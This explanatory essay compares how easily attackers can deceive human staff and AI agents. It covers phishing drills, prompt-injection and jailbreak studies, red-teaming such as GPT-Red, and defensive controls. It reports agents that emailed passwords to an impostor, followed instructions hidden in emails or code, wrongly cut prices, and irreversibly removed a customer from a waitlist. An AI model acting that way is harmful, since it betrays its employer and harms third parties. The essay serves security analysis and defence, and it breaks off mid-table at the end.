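# Security comparisons between humans and AI agents, and the analogy to self-driving cars

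## Background: how people and AI agents are attacked, and what the comparisons measure

Security comparisons between humans and AI agents measure which of the two an attacker can more easily turn against their employer when both do the same job with the same access. These comparisons now matter in practice because companies connect language models to email, payments and internal files, and let them act in those systems.

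*Phishing for Lobsters* (Varonis, 2026) describes a phishing test on an AI assistant that handled the inbox of a company's engineering team. Varonis, a security company, set up the assistant on the agent platform OpenClaw and filled its mailbox with invented but realistic business records. It then sent a message under the team lead's name from an outside Gmail account, saying that a system was down and asking for the passwords to it. The assistant searched the mailbox, found cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins, and emailed them to the outside address. It did so even when its configuration told it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. A casual request for that week's customer list also got the tester a file on 247 customers. The case illustrates most of the issues in comparing the security of humans and AI agents, but Varonis sells security products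 and tested only four scenarios on one set-up, so the results show that such attacks can work, not how often they do.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, a browser or a code terminal to carry out a task. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) distinguishes agents from ordinary language models, which mainly produce content, by their ability to act. A lie that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can therefore make an agent send someone a file it shouldn't. A human operator is a person doing the same job as an AI agent with the same access.

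Social engineering is deceiving a target into doing something harmful, for example by posing as its boss. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to obtain a password, a payment or a click. The false team lead's email is a clear example of both, whether a person or an AI agent reads it.

Prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when he hides it in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a command in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him for interview. An attacker could likewise send the company inbox what looks like a supplier's newsletter, with a hidden instruction to forward the latest contract. A human operator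 might never see the instruction, because an email carries headers, metadata and often two versions of its text, one formatted and one plain. TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* quotes an executive at the security firm Proofpoint on recent attacks in which the two versions were completely different.

### Why a language model takes in instructions and data together

When the agent opens an email, its software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email, in that order, into one long text with separators between them. The model breaks this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the next token from the whole sequence. It repeats this until it has written a reply or a command to one of its tools. If it writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the same text, and the cycle starts again. *The Landscape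 of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the mixing of trusted and untrusted inputs in a single sequence, where an attacker's text can imitate trusted input.

Older systems had the same fault, and engineers repaired it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that a new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name or address. Programmers now prevent this by passing the query and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber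 Security Centre, argues that language models may never get such a repair, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, and can mark outside text as data. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither creates a boundary between instructions and data.

The odds of a successful prompt injection can still be low. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret, and none succeeded. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

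Sources disagree about how closely prompt injection resembles the deception of people. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer service worker, who hears misleading stories all day and whose employer therefore limits what he can do. The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) weakens this distinction with the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. That claim may be false, and an agent or a person would have to check it in much the same way. Two widely available injection detectors could barely tell emails with invented claims of authority from neutral ones, scoring between 0.43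 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

So the categories overlap, but a model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to the other. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a fraudster in conversations with agents that could move money and open private records. They ran the tasks once with deception alone and once with injected commands added to the fraudster's messages. On the Chinese-language tasks, adding the commands raised the fraudster's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8%, but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because the crude commands revealed the fraud.

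### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the evidence is reported as an attack success rate. Strictly defined, this is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, for a stated set of attacks, targets and rules. Researchers also use the term when they divide by the number of conversations, scenarios or targets instead.

A hypothetical test shows how much this matters. Testers try ten scenarios, such as obtaining the payroll file or getting a false invoice paid, on each of four agents. They hold one conversation with each agent for each scenario and make five attempts per conversation. Eight attempts succeed, in six conversations that involve four of the scenarios and three of the agents.

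| Unit counted | With a success | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Conversations | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Scenarios | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Targets (agents) | 3 | 4 | 75% |

All four figures are correct. Suppose the company's staff fell for 10% of the messages in a phishing drill. The agents look safer than the staff if we use the 4% figure and less safe if we use the 15% figure, but only the 4% has the same kind of denominator as the drill's 10%.

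Published results vary just as widely. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) analyses a contest in which participants made 1.8 million attack attempts and over 60,000 succeeded, a little over 3%. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%, but also a success rate of 100% when counting agents rather than chats.

An attack's success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets before researchers record a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a forbidden request. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. However, for each request it drew 392 responses with its own method and kept the most promising, while the rival method got a single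 response. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then at least one of *k* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A method that succeeds on 1% of single tries would therefore succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. VentureBeat reports that in one graphical computer-use test without safeguards, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

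Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately. Their cases are all AI systems. Both conditions are harder to meet when comparing people with agents, starting with what counts as a successful attack.

Phishing tests on people usually measure whether they click. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which concluded that organisations should also count leaked credentials and reports to the security team. An employee who clicks but then grows suspicious and closes the page fails a click-based test, even though they leaked no credentials.

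*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) measures detection and compliance separately for email agents. An agent detects a phishing email if it reports, archives or ignores it, or unsubscribes. It complies if it clicks the link, provides the information or drafts an unsafe reply. An agent that sends a harmless reply does neither, and some models missed most of the phishing emails but complied with far fewer. The choice of emails affected the results even more. Six agents detected every phishing email drawn from old public collections and complied with none. On emails refined against agents' responses, four of nine agents detected fewer than 10% and complied with more than 45%.

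He and colleagues count an attack as successful only if money or sensitive information actually leaves, which is close to what an employer cares about. By this measure, an agent that tells the fraudster the money is on its way but never makes the transfer has resisted the attack. The researchers therefore counted such claims separately and found 195 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Chinese tasks.

### Skill at attacking and resistance to attack

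Security comparisons between humans and AI agents measure either how well each attacks or how often each succumbs to attacks.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of attackers. The team, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan, hired ten professionals to break into a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission, and set several AI agents the same task. One agent was the team's own ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents and a checking module reviews what they find. The professionals and the agents all started with a student's access rights. The researchers compared about ten hours of work and scored each weakness found on difficulty and severity.

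ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, behind the winner's 111.4 and ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings (82%) were valid, while eight of the professionals submitted only valid findings. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour quoted in the paper's abstract is for a cheaper version that finished behind five of the ten professionals. The test was also easier than a real intrusion, because the IT staff knew about it and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. There were too few participants for meaningful statistical tests.

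Later comparisons of human and AI attackers have had mixed results. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams using AI solved hacking challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes a study of romance scams in which bots persuaded 46% of their targets to install a suspicious app, while human scammers persuaded 18%. The study is relevant to the fraud that human operators will face, but all the targets were people, so it doesn't show how well an AI agent would have resisted the same scams.

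The ARTEMIS study also doesn't measure how often agents can be deceived. Its rules barred phishing and social engineering, and nobody tried to deceive the agents. The researchers still had a person watch each agent throughout, partly because they considered agents "susceptible to adversarial attacks". A company choosing a person or an agent to run its inbox needs to know how often outsiders could trick them into handing over files, and skill at finding weak servers is poor evidence of that. The Varonis assistant sent the passwords to someone posing as the team lead, although in another scenario the same set-up showed enough technical skill to inspect a malicious login request, trace where it led and stop before granting access.

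The argument for agents as the safer operators is that attackers will eventually succeed against them less often than against people. Attackers now succeed against both at some average rate, and developers are working to lower the rate for agents. Once it falls below the human rate, even if agents can still be tricked, a company that gives its inbox to an agent should lose fewer secrets and less money, according to this argument. Similarly, a city would have fewer crashes if it replaced its drivers with self-driving cars that crash less often per mile. The argument assumes that the attacks in the tests resemble those that reach the inbox, that agents and people would face a similar mix of attacks, and that fewer failures means less harm.

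## The case that agents are, or soon will be, safer than human operators

People who compare AI agents with self-driving cars think critics hold machines to a higher standard than humans. The blog essay *The Autonomous Car Paradox* makes this comparison for agent security. Human drivers crash every day and hardly anyone comments, but one wrong decision by an autonomous car makes the evening news. In the limited areas where they operate, the best autonomous cars now have fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers. The essay says we compare machines "to a fantasy of perfection" when we should compare them to people. A company would make the same mistake if it rejected an agent merely because attackers can trick it.

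A comment in DeepLearning.AI's *Phishing for Agents* reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning cars. It argues that programming agents to resist phishing seems easier than training most people to do so, and predicts that "in the long term, agents will make online interactions safer". The comment follows a report of an experiment by Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University, who planted Reddit posts that led shopping agents to a malicious website. Every agent they tested gave away credit card details in 10 out of 10 trials. The prediction therefore depends on agents being easier to fix than people, and doesn't require them to be safer already.

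OpenAI similarly expects a "maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human agent, although using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost (*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, 2026). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the company also said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Supporters of the argument can accept this, because companies employ people even though nobody has solved scams against them either.

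The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The right standard for an agent is the person who would otherwise do the job, not a system that never fails.
2. Attackers often succeed against people.
3. In tests, attackers succeed less often against agents.
4. Agents become harder to trick faster than people do, so any agents that are still easier to trick won't stay that way for long.
5. Therefore a company that replaces human operators with agents lowers its risk, now or soon.

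The argument is strongest if it covers only the best agents, configured sensibly. A company can choose which agent it uses, so the failures of bad agents don't weaken the argument.

### How often people fall for phishing

The best data on people comes from phishing drills, in which an employer sends its own staff fake phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al.) analysed a drill that UC San Diego Health ran in 2023 on 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Employees received a fake email about once a month for eight months during their normal work, and failed if they clicked the link in it. They failed on about 12.7% of all emails sent. The rate depended heavily on the email. For example, 1.8% of recipients clicked to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked to see a change to the vacation policy. By the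 end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

Other large workplaces have similar click rates. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 phishing drills at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. The university's 19,341 faculty and staff clicked on 12.47% of the emails. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm with emails rated on a difficulty scale from NIST, the US standards agency. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones.

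In drills like these, many employees get the same email. Spear phishing, which tailors the email to its target, works far better. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, built an AI tool that searched the web for information about each target, compiled a profile and wrote a personalised email. They divided 101 participants into four groups. Of those sent ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for personalised emails written by human experts, 54% for those written by the tool, and 56% when the tool had some human help.

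These percentages are rough because each group had only about 25 people. The true rate for personalised emails could be anywhere from a third to three quarters, although the gap between personalised and ordinary emails is too large to be due to chance. The participants may also have been unusually trusting, since the researchers recruited them around universities with a $5 gift card or donation and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An accountant who gets an unexpected message about an invoice has more reason to be careful.

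Even so, the experiment strengthens the case for agents, because it suggests that people will face more convincing attacks. Personalised phishing used to require an expert's time, but Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Employees who now see mostly generic phishing can therefore expect more personalised attacks like those that fooled half the participants.

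Click rates also exaggerate how much harm people do. In the drills where Hydari and colleagues had data on whether staff submitted their credentials, only 2.99% did. A company estimating how often its staff would give away a password should therefore use a figure nearer 3% than 12%, and agents have to beat the lower figure. Employees also protect one another by reporting suspicious emails, which lets the security team warn everybody else. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that their reports quickly exposed new phishing campaigns. In 36% to 55% of campaigns at the firm that Rozema and Davis studied, someone reported the email before anyone clicked.

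### How little training helps

Companies would have less reason to replace people if training could make them much harder to fool. The UC San Diego Health drill was also a randomised trial of training. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error page, while those in four other groups saw a training page, which was either plain text or interactive, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them. On average, the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the emails, they found that training lowered the odds of failure by 9.5%. The annual security course made no measurable difference, since employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it a year before.

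One reason is that few people paid attention to the training. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions, and more than half lasted less than ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing again, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other studies of training are no more encouraging. Rozema and Davis found that it had no significant effect on whether people clicked on phishing emails or reported them. Lain and colleagues found that training pages could make employees more likely to fall for phishing. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on a fake email and seeing the training page raised an employee's chance of clicking on the next one by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people. The effect largely disappeared when the page explained how phishing plays on emotions and mental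 shortcuts, or urged employees to report suspicious emails, so better training might help more than what most companies use now.

Companies can also protect employees without changing their behaviour. The main recommendations in UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* are two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. If an employee opens a fake login page, such a password manager won't fill in the password, which gives the employee a second chance to notice the fraud. A fair comparison would therefore be between a well-configured agent and an employee who has these protections.

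### How often agents fail in tests

Agents do very well on ordinary phishing. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 381 emails, and it had a detection rate of 97.25% with no false alarms. People did much worse in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), where 30 participants each sorted 146 emails. They mistook 25.3% of the phishing emails for legitimate ones and 11.2% of the legitimate emails for phishing. The two studies used different emails, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large and the model is now old.

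However, sorting emails is easier than running an inbox, because the instructions alert the model to a possible threat. Heiding and colleagues found that models did significantly better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. An agent answering customers and finding files usually gets no such hint.

For agents that handle an inbox, the most useful evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who adapted phishing emails to each of six agents. One model repeatedly revised the instructions that another used to write the emails, and the researchers kept a revision only if the new emails were realistic and worked better against that particular agent. They then scored each agent from 0 to 1, with higher scores for missing phishing emails, complying with them and misjudging harmless ones. The score of Qwen3.7-Plus, a Chinese model, rose from 0.12 to 0.95. The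 same process changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash comparatively little. A supporter of agents can reply that a company should choose one of those two. A more skilled attacker might still fool them, but would also fool more employees.

Supporters can also cite the low success rates of attacks in public contests. In the contest that Zou, Lin and colleagues analysed, a little over 3% of attempts succeeded. That is well below the click rates in workplace phishing drills and about the same as the rate at which university staff gave up their credentials.

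An agent can also resist an attack for poor reasons. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents that received an email claiming that their owners' accounts had been compromised. Both recognised it as social engineering and refused to comply. But they checked identities through the same platforms that an attacker might have taken over, and then treated each other's agreement as confirmation. Judged only by outcome, both agents succeeded, but the same reasoning could fail against an attacker who actually controlled an owner's account.

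Results depend on the set-up as well as the model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts human failure rates in phishing simulations at about 9% to 20%, and reports that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time under certain standing instructions. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for instructions that were valid but harmful, and few companies would write such instructions by accident. But a company still can't assume that an agent's failure rate in a published test will hold under the company's own instructions.

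### Why agents might improve faster than people

Supporters give several reasons to think that agents have an advantage that will grow. One is that agents don't get tired. Phishing exploits limited attention, time pressure and routine, as Hydari and colleagues note. A model doesn't have to rush through email to get to other work, and it runs the same computation on the last email of the day as on the first.

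An agent's behaviour can still drift, because it may carry notes and earlier messages forward from one email to the next. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes this happening during the public email challenge that nobody won. After a few hundred attacks, his assistant began skipping emails because they looked like more of the same. He had to restart it several times, an option employers don't have with a tired employee. Skipping emails didn't expose the secret, but in a company's inbox it could mean ignoring real customers.

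Another claimed advantage is that an agent reads every message in full, including the sender's address and technical details that people skip. This helps if the agent acts on what it reads. The Varonis assistant received the request for passwords from an outside Gmail address and sent them anyway. Reading everything also exposes an agent to more attacks. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff opened only about 35% of the fake phishing emails in the drills that tracked this. People avoid some phishing attacks simply by not opening the email, and an agent that reads the whole inbox loses that protection.

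The third advantage is that one update can correct every copy of an agent. With security training, companies have to persuade thousands of employees one by one, and at UC San Diego Health most of them closed the training page. When a developer trains a model to resist an attack, every agent that runs on the new version gets the improvement. Companies that stay on an older version don't benefit, but switching a whole department to a new model is much easier than changing the habits of its staff.

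Developers can also train models on attacks that have already worked. Early agents often obeyed commands planted in a web page because they had not been trained to resist them. OpenAI says that most attacks it now knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the model to refuse. Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, agrees that the laboratories' training appears to make such attacks much harder. Automation could speed up this training. Tan and colleagues used their procedure only to attack agents, but a developer could use a similar one to find thousands of emails that fool an agent, more than any employer could use in drills for its staff, then train the model on them and repeat the process.

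But attackers improve too. As models learned to ignore crude commands, attackers began to mix in social engineering. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that looked like a colleague's follow-up about restructuring a department and worked 50% of the time in testing. Attackers can also automate their search for weaknesses, and they need only one that the developer missed. Security training for people has made slow progress, so agents will likely improve faster than people against a fixed set of attacks. That doesn't show that developers will find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers find new ones, which they must do for agents to become safer.

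### Which parts are facts and which are inferences

The view that an agent need only be safer than the person it replaces is a judgement about standards, and a reasonable one for a company that must give the job to somebody. Large field studies show that people often fall for phishing. In tests, some agents fail less often than people, but only in some set-ups and against some attacks. The claim that agents will improve faster than people is a forecast.

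The conclusion that replacing people with agents lowers risk is an inference from tests to real use, and it depends on the human tests as much as on the agent tests. UC San Diego Health set its email system to let the fake phishing through, but its filters might have quarantined the same emails from a real attacker. In the agent tests, Tan and colleagues scored the actions that agents chose and the replies they drafted without carrying any of them out, so later safeguards had no chance to stop the harm.

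Differences like these can reverse a ranking. Suppose that people fail 12.7% of the time in drills and agents 3% of the time in contests, but that in real use, filters stop nine out of ten phishing emails aimed at people and none of the hidden instructions aimed at agents. Attackers would then succeed with about 1.3% of the emails they send to people and 3% of their attempts on agents. Attacks on agents would succeed more than twice as often as attacks on people, even though agents failed only about a quarter as often in the tests.

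## The case against the claim, and the view that failure rates should not decide

Two groups reject the conclusion that a company lowers its risk by replacing people with agents. One thinks agents are easier to trick than people and that better training won't fully fix this. The other thinks attackers will sometimes trick whoever does the job, human or agent, so a company should worry less about which fails more often and more about how much damage either can do when deceived.

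### What protects a human worker

In their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan give the fullest account of why people should be harder to trick. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. Even an overworked employee would refuse, which they attribute to three layers of defence.

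People first rely on general instincts, which let them judge tone, motive and risk from very little information and make them especially careful about actions that could go badly wrong or that they can't reverse. The next layer is social learning. People who deal with each other repeatedly remember who helped and who cheated, and emotions such as gratitude and anger lead them to treat each accordingly. Finally, employers train workers for the situation, with procedures, approvals and rules about when to call a manager.

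Together these defences let the worker judge what is normal in his job, who is asking, and whether the request is appropriate. He also stops and reconsiders when something feels off, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex.

They think language models lack most of this. A model receives the restaurant's rules and the customer's words as one continuous text, and doesn't learn from repeated dealings with the same people. Asked whether a fast-food worker should give a customer all the money, a chatbot will answer no, but it can't distinguish running a real till from discussing a hypothetical one. A worker with doubts asks his boss, while a model tends to decide without asking, because developers train it to give answers and to please the user. They also train it mainly on typical cases, while attackers look for unusual ones.

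Memory, which helps people recognise a cheat, can make an agent less safe. The same pair point out in another essay, quoted by Willison (2025), that an attacker's text can remain in an agent's saved history and affect what it does later. Clearing the history removes the attack, but also everything the agent had recorded about the job.

Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery and false urgency that wouldn't fool a third-grader. Their essay supports this with examples but gives no failure rates for models or people. Some of the examples also show human defences failing. In one, a scammer phoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

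The drive-through also shows people at their best, because the worker can see and hear the customer. An email removes the face, the voice and often the shared history. The UC San Diego staff who clicked the vacation-policy email had all the instincts the essay describes. The argument is stronger where the operator knows the people he deals with. An engineer who got the Varonis email might have wondered why his team lead was writing from a Gmail account, and could have phoned him.

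Some of these weaknesses may be temporary. Schneier and Raghavan regard overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, and the missing interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency, so developers could presumably correct all three. But they think resistance to prompt injection requires fundamental scientific advances, and they don't know whether a model can ever be immune while it receives trusted commands and outside text through the same channel.

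Schneier's more recent statements are similar. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, from September 2026, he calls coding agents "not yet trustworthy". He cites researchers who found 120 company websites whose documentation for AI systems pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that would contact their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed. Coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved in the installations. But one of the researchers said the people supervising the agents don't question such documentation either. So the experiment shows that agents are too trusting, but not that they are more trusting than people.

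In November, Schneier (2026) still held in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* that AI systems don't share human context. But he now worries less about people hacking AI than about people hacking with AI and AI systems exploiting loopholes on their own.

### Why the AI Now Institute advises against agents in sensitive settings

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry, bases its case on an attack it demonstrated in July 2026. Its researchers asked coding agents to check other people's software for security problems, a use that vendors advertise. Instructions hidden in the software made the agents run malicious code on the user's computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack worked on standard installations of Claude Code and Codex in modes where the agent approves its own commands.

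AI Now argues that developers can't fix this in the model, because models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can either run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It gives the same advice about agents whose output informs security decisions or feeds an automated process that doesn't clean it first. Few companies could follow this advice and still let an agent manage an inbox that gives access to passwords.

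A company might respond by having a person approve each risky action, but AI Now doubts that this is enough. Reviewers may trust the machine's judgement over their own, which psychologists call automation bias. They may also see so many requests that they start approving them without reading them properly, a problem known as "prompt fatigue". In a hurried workplace, the attacker could then have as much control as if nobody were reviewing anything.

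This argument is most persuasive where a single successful attack would be disastrous. A low average failure rate is little comfort to a power grid operator if an attacker needs to succeed only once and nobody knows how many working attacks remain undiscovered. But the demonstration had no human comparison group and doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. AI Now warns that there is probably a way to compromise an agent in any use. The same is probably true of any employee, so a company that heeds the warning still has to ask whether its staff would do better.

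The models in the demonstration are no longer the newest. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, but was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents. The better score therefore doesn't show that AI Now's attack would fail. The argument about architecture doesn't depend on particular models, and others in the field share it. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of generative AI.

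### Limiting what a deceived operator can do

OpenAI accepts that some attacks will succeed, and bases its defences on a comparison between agents and customer service workers. In its example, a worker can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and others will threaten him. His employer gives him rules but expects that someone will eventually mislead him, so its software limits how much he can refund and flags likely phishing emails, whether or not he has noticed anything wrong. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in the agent's position and giving the agent the same ones.

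OpenAI decides where to put controls by looking for two things that an attack needs. These are a source, which is a way to influence the agent, such as an email, and a sink, which is an action that is dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to an outsider. An agent that handles email has to read messages from strangers, so the company can't remove the source, but it can guard the sink. When a safeguard in ChatGPT detects that the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

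David C reaches a similar view from the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which an outsider tricks a program into using its special privileges on his behalf. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He recommends that designers assume the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use, and restrict those tools with ordinary software. He cites one simple rule, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule would have stopped the Varonis assistant from searching for passwords for someone writing from an outside address, but it would also stop an assistant from looking up a contract for a real customer who had lost his copy.

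Limits on refunds can matter more than failure rates. Suppose that fraudsters make 1,000 false refund claims. A human operator who falls for 3% of them and can refund up to $500 each time would cost the company at most $15,000. An AI agent that falls for 6% but can refund only $50 each time would cost it at most $3,000. But if the company also gave the human operator a $50 limit, that operator's maximum loss would fall to $1,500. So companies have good reason to set limits before they compare operators, but failure rates still matter once the limits are equal.

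Limits also protect against failures that involve no attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what he wanted, and then couldn't reverse the removal. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with international partners, combines both objections to the claim. It recommends that organisations limit agents to low-risk tasks, as AI Now's argument would suggest, and strictly control what agents can access. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it also recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

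Limits can fail too. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers got around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a protective setting, and that OpenAI had to patch it. Safeguards that require the user to confirm an action also depend on the kind of human attention that AI Now doubts.

### Whether models will resist deception better than people

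OpenAI's case for limits doesn't depend on agents remaining easy to deceive. In March 2026, the company recommended limits while also forecasting that the most intelligent models will resist social engineering better than people. It has since reported rapid progress.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and rewarded the defending models for resisting them while still completing their tasks. In one test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

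An agent that reads email mostly faces indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content, and these still work more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times the direct rate. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

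These results weaken any claim about gullibility that relies on models from early 2026. They don't confirm the forecast, because none of them measures how often people fall for comparable attacks. The 0.05% figure comes from the attacker that OpenAI used in training, and a different attacker might succeed more often.

GPT-Red also deceived an agent in real use. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The agent may have run on an older model than GPT-5.6. The system did not allow prices below 50 cents, but that limit was too low to prevent the loss.

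### The factual questions in dispute

The disagreement is partly about standards, such as whether an agent in a sensitive job must be safer than a person or safe in absolute terms. The rest depends on five questions of fact:

1. Do agents have a safety record like that of self-driving cars? Supporters of agents rely on the analogy, but cars rarely face attackers. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, recalls research in which tape on a stop sign prevented self-driving cars from seeing it, but knows of no real cases of such attacks.
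2. Do people and agents fail on the same attacks? Schneier and Raghavan think that models fall for tricks that people see through, while OpenAI finds that the best attacks on agents increasingly resemble social engineering. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that some real phishing emails now target both the reader and his AI assistant.
3. Does a lower average failure rate mean that agents are safer? Supporters compare averages, while critics worry about unusual attacks that an average can hide.
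4. Do contests and tests resemble real use? Supporters need low failure rates to persist when agents have real permissions and face real attackers. Critics need their demonstrations to work outside the laboratory.
5. How much harm does each failure cause? The answer depends on how often attackers can try again, whether one weakness affects many agents at once, and how much a deceived operator can give away.

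## What the evidence on self-driving cars consists of, and whether agents have its equivalent

The claim that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers rests mainly on the record of one company, Waymo. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 95% fewer crashes per mile that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers in the same areas. The figure was 91% at 96 million miles, so the advantage has lasted as the service has grown.

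Waymo publishes rates for several levels of severity, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
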